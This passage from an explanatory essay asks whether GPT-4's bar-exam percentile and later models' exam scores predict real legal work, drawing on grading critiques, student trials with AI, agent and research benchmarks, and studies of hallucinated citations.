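All the percentiles for the written half are based on GPT-4's score of 140 out of 200, and Martínez doubts that score too. He finds three ways in which the marking differed from how states mark the exam.

- Official graders work from a detailed guide to the issues in each question. Katz and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" from Maryland, whose examiners don't say what marks those answers got.
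- Official graders have training in marking bar exams. The two authors who marked GPT-4's answers were experienced in law but reported no such training.
- Official graders begin by marking 30 sample essays blind, until they agree on what a given mark means. The two authors knew whose answers they were reading.

The last of these is the most worrying, given Casetext's stake in the outcome. The authors did ask colleagues for a second opinion. According to the 2023 draft, these colleagues received "blinded samples" and assessed them independently. The 2024 version describes "selected samples" and no longer mentions blinding.

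That version also contains the authors' fullest defence. They acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official process, but say they debated each mark and tried to be conservative. They think their marks are unlikely to be wrong enough to change the conclusion, and they have posted GPT-4's answers online for anyone to judge.

This defence is good enough to support the conclusion that GPT-4 passed, as Martínez accepts, because the marks would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to turn a 298 into a fail. It is not enough to support a ranking, because so many candidates score close to the average that a small error can move the percentile a lot. Martínez calculates that if the written score were nine points too high, GPT-4's essays would drop from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th. But nobody has shown that the marks are too high. An unblinded grader can also be too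 strict, and the second readers gave marks that were as high or higher.

Martínez has some indirect evidence that they were generous. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on two school English exams and the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination, and scored far below the 90th percentile on all three. But OpenAI had those essays graded for writing quality, whereas a bar essay earns marks mostly for finding the legal issues and applying the right rules. The law-school exams he cites are more relevant. GPT-4 scored below average on them, with a B in tax and a C-minus in criminal law.

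### What a lower rank means

Martínez places GPT-4 at the 45th percentile of those who passed, so it scored roughly as well as a typical new lawyer, although headlines about his paper made it sound as though GPT-4 had done badly. Among first-time candidates, he puts GPT-3.5 at the 2nd percentile, so GPT-4 gained 60 percentile points. He calls the gain impressive, though it is smaller than the 80 points OpenAI claimed.

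A high rank on the bar exam has little value to candidates, because they only need to pass and few employers care by how much. Martínez compared the exam to a military fitness test, according to NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*. A recruit who has to run a mile in seven minutes may not train to run it faster, even if he could. The scores of people who passed may therefore understate what they could do with more preparation, and outscoring half of them does not show that GPT-4 knows more law than that half could learn.

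Martínez concludes that if the exam is a valid measure of a lawyer's ability, GPT-4 has less of that ability than people thought, especially in writing, which he considers closest to a lawyer's daily work. He doubts that the exam is a valid measure, for reasons much like Albert's, and Bender rejects the idea outright for language models. A critic who agrees with Bender therefore can't also cite the 15th percentile as proof that GPT-4 writes like a bad lawyer.

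## Whether exam success predicts real legal work

In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in AI as Normal Technology that they would rather see studies of professionals doing their jobs with AI than exam scores. They knew of two promising ones, one on programming and one on writing. They called contests between a professional and a bot misguided, because they found it far-fetched that ChatGPT could replace professionals. Researchers have since run several studies of AI-assisted work in law, along with many contests between professionals and bots.

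### Law students working with AI

In the latest trial, dated April 2026, Nicholas Bednar, Daniel Schwarcz and two colleagues at the University of Minnesota gave about 100 upper-level law students a problem on an obscure subject, restrictions that stay attached to personal property. Each student played a law-firm associate and had 75 minutes to write a memo explaining the rule, using five sources. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other worked without AI. The AI group finished faster and did 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*.

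Both groups then applied the rule to a client's facts without AI. The students who had used AI earlier did better on this task too, although the researchers had expected them to understand less, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author had commented on a draft of the study. Finally, everyone had twenty minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. A tool that reliably worked at the level of a good lawyer shouldn't make good memos worse, though students had little time to reject its bad suggestions.

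An earlier trial, also led by Schwarcz, had 127 students from Minnesota and Michigan do six tasks, such as drafting a contract or writing an email to a client. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent, a tool that combines a language model with a library of legal sources (Law Quadrangle, 2025). Both tools substantially improved the quality of work on four of the six tasks (LawNext, *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve*, 2025).

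*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first trial in the series, which randomly assigned students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4 and graded the results blind. GPT-4 made the students much faster, but improved the quality of their analysis "only slightly and inconsistently".

The trial's result may not count against the bar score. An assistant about as able as its user will save time without making the work much better, and Martínez's recalculation put GPT-4 level with a typical new lawyer. The result fits that ranking better than a ranking in the top tenth. The trial is indirect evidence for either ranking, because it measured students using GPT-4, and some of them may have used it badly.

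All three trials used students and fairly well-defined assignments. The tasks also differed between trials, so the growing benefit from 2024 to 2026 is not a clean measure of how much the models improved.

### AI working alone

The hardest tests of legal work now use agents, which are models that work through many steps on their own, such as opening files and running searches. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, published one such test in May 2026. Each task gives the agent an instruction and a set of client documents, and requires it to hand in a piece of work (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*, 2026).

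The company Vals AI tests models on 120 unpublished tasks from this benchmark. On 19 November 2026 the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the individual requirements but met every requirement in only 27% of tasks, according to the company's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026).

The two figures are compatible because the tasks have so many requirements. *Parthenon Law* (2026) gives a median of 57 per task for the full benchmark. If a model had a 96.3% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all 57 would be

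0.963⁵⁷ ≈ 0.12.

The actual figure of 27% is higher, probably because a model's misses cluster in some tasks and because some tasks are shorter. On the same assumption, a model would need to meet 98.8% of requirements to complete half of such tasks without a miss. Whether 27% is a poor result depends on who reads the work, because a supervising lawyer may quickly spot a missing point that a client without a lawyer might never find.

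Results on legal research are similar. For *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys write 413 questions and list everything a correct answer to each must contain. The models could search the web and a database of court decisions. An answer counted as correct only if it met every requirement and its citations passed a check. The best of thirteen models released between February and June 2026 answered 42.9% of the questions correctly. By 5 November, the best score on the public leaderboard, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), was 55.8%.

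Neither leaderboard includes lawyers, so the low scores don't show that the models do worse than people. Both also use language models to mark the answers. Drozdov and colleagues compared their model's marking with that of three attorneys. It agreed with the majority of the attorneys on 87% of the items, while the attorneys agreed with one another on 83%. That is reassuring for marking against a detailed checklist, but it may not hold for looser marking. When Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had models grade written judgments for a Polish legal exam, the grades often differed from those of the official examiners.

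In a Stanford study, 16 law professors compared answers to contract-law questions without knowing who wrote them. In nearly 3,000 comparisons, they preferred the AI's answer to another professor's 75% of the time, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*. Scottish Legal News' *Invitation to cheat* reported that the professors also flagged the AI's answers as misleading or harmful far less often. But the researchers were testing whether AI could tutor students, and explaining contract law to a student is more like taking an exam than advising a client.

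An October 2025 study by Vals AI tested work closer to legal practice. Lawyers, ChatGPT and three specialised legal products answered the same 210 research questions, and law firms and academics graded the answers blind. ChatGPT's answers were accurate 80% of the time and the lawyers' answers 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The lawyers did better in about a third of the question categories, especially where they had to distinguish similar precedents or reconcile conflicting ones.

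Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis declined to take part, and a third large vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication. Because vendors who expect bad results can stay away, the study could make specialised products as a group look better than they are. This doesn't affect the gap between ChatGPT and the lawyers, which is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can't do legal work at all.

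### Do better exam scores go with better work?

Current models score higher than GPT-4 did on bar-exam questions. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on MBE questions. Scores ranged from 77.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 95.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-4 had averaged 75.7%. The twelve models also scored between 72% and 94% on multiple-choice questions from law-school exams. GPT-4 received mediocre grades on the law-school exams that Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave it in 2023.

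Models' scores differ more on written exams than on multiple choice. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen3-235B were within three points of each other on multiple-choice questions in Taiwan, but that differences between models were much larger on open-ended questions. Five models reached the standard for admission to the bar. In Poland, Karp and colleagues tested three models on a 2025 exam for joining a public-procurement tribunal. All three did well enough on the knowledge test, but none passed the part in which candidates write a judgment.

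None of this shows that an exam predicts legal work. The direct test of predictive validity is whether the models that do better on the exam also do better at the work. The evidence is thin, but Chen and colleagues happen to provide some, because they also ran their twelve models on Harvey's agent benchmark. They work for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI and had two of its own models in the comparison. Four of the twelve also appear on Vals AI's research leaderboard:

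| Model | MBE | Harvey's benchmark | Legal research, fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.9% | 55.5% | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.7% | 86.9% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.3% | 80.9% | 41.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.3% | 60.5% | 10.6% |

(The scores on Harvey's benchmark appear to be the share of requirements met, which is why they are so much higher than 27%.)

Across all twelve models, the correlation between the MBE and Harvey's benchmark is about 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The corresponding figure for Nevada's lawyers was at most about 0.35. But the 0.14 is very fragile, and rises to about 0.65 without Google's two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4. Half of the twelve are also versions of just two underlying models, and several score so close to the maximum on the MBE that their scores barely differ. A buyer who picked the model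 with the best bar score would have picked badly, but one can't conclude from these results that the exam predicts nothing.

Drozdov and colleagues' results suggest why. They also had the models answer from memory, without tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro then earned 60.8% of the available marks, counting partly correct answers, which tied it for second place behind Claude Opus 4.8. With tools it earned 75.4% but fell to tenth. It cited four authorities per answer on average, while Opus 4.8 cited more than eight. Gemini seems to be good at recalling law but poor at researching it, a clear example of the mismatch Bender warned about.

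Memory alone also helps little with this kind of work. Without tools, even Opus 4.8 got only 8.7% of the answers fully right. The MBE rewards remembering the law, so it leaves out much of what made the best models good at research.

Supporters of exam scores can point out that Haiku came last of the four on both the MBE and the research test. They can also point out that tests of legal work rank models differently from one another. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks eighth of 91 models on Vals AI's research leaderboard but 29th of 44 on its version of Harvey's benchmark. If "legal work" covers abilities this different, no single score could predict performance on all of it.

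These results are for models from 2026. They can't make GPT-4's score of 297 good evidence in hindsight, because people can make a correct forecast for bad reasons. We also can't infer what present systems lack from GPT-4's mistakes, such as its C-minus in criminal law.

### Invented cases

The best-known failure of legal AI is citing cases that don't exist. Courts fined lawyers over AI-assisted filings in New York in 2023 and in Iowa in 2025, and a Colorado lawyer was suspended, according to Midwest Frontier AI. In 2026 a federal prosecutor in North Carolina with a thirty-year career resigned after reportedly using AI to catch up on a filing. Lou and Shin (2026) note in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that prominent law firms were still submitting invented material in April 2026.

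Such cases show real harm to clients and lawyers, but their number doesn't show how often AI gets the law wrong. To calculate an error rate, one would also need the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI, which nobody knows. If courts had found 1,000 filings with invented citations, that would be 5% of 20,000 AI-assisted filings, but only 0.05% of two million. The count also leaves out invented citations that no one noticed, and it can rise while the tools improve if more people use them.

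Researchers who choose the questions themselves can measure how often a tool hallucinates, meaning that it makes false or unsupported statements. According to Karp and colleagues, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that look up legal sources before answering, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of responses. This was strong evidence against vendors' claims that their products were free of hallucinations, but it is weaker evidence about today's products because models have improved a great deal since then. In newer tests by Drozdov and colleagues, 4.3% of answers met every legal requirement but failed because a cited link was invalid or led to the wrong authority. That figure excludes bad citations in answers that were also wrong in other ways.

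### Missing facts, in medicine and in law

Exam questions come with the facts already sorted, a complaint Daneshjou made about medicine and Albert about law. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) partly addresses this complaint by describing a system that had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. The system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

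This result gives some support to the view that exam success was an early sign of real ability, because the task included gathering the facts. It doesn't show that exam scores predicted the result. The cases were also simulated, so the system got a usable answer whenever it asked the right question. Real patients forget things, misunderstand the question or leave out what embarrasses them.

Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave nearly 1,300 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever source they liked. Working alone from the same descriptions, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. Participants using the chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the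 group without them.

The chatbot results clearly illustrate Bender and Hanna's distinction between answering questions and helping someone. A supporter can reply that the chatbots had the medical knowledge, that some of the trouble arose because people left out details, and that all three chatbots are now old. A newer model might ask for those details.

It is doubtful that current models are good at noticing when a legal question lacks a fact needed to answer it, such as which state's law applies. Chen and colleagues tested twelve models on whether they noticed the gap and identified what was missing. The best scored 59.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.2%, despite scoring 95.9% on the MBE.

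Lou and Shin think legal benchmarks have the same weakness as exams, because lawyers have already removed the irrelevant facts from the questions and put the rest in order. They accept such tests as a reasonable guide to how well a model will serve a lawyer, who can do that sorting, but not to how well it will serve people without one. When they rewrote law-school exam questions to resemble what such people might type, all three models they tested scored lower. About three-quarters of civil cases in American state courts involve at least one person without a lawyer. A tenant facing eviction who asks a chatbot for help is much like Bean's participants, and may not know that the date on the notice matters.
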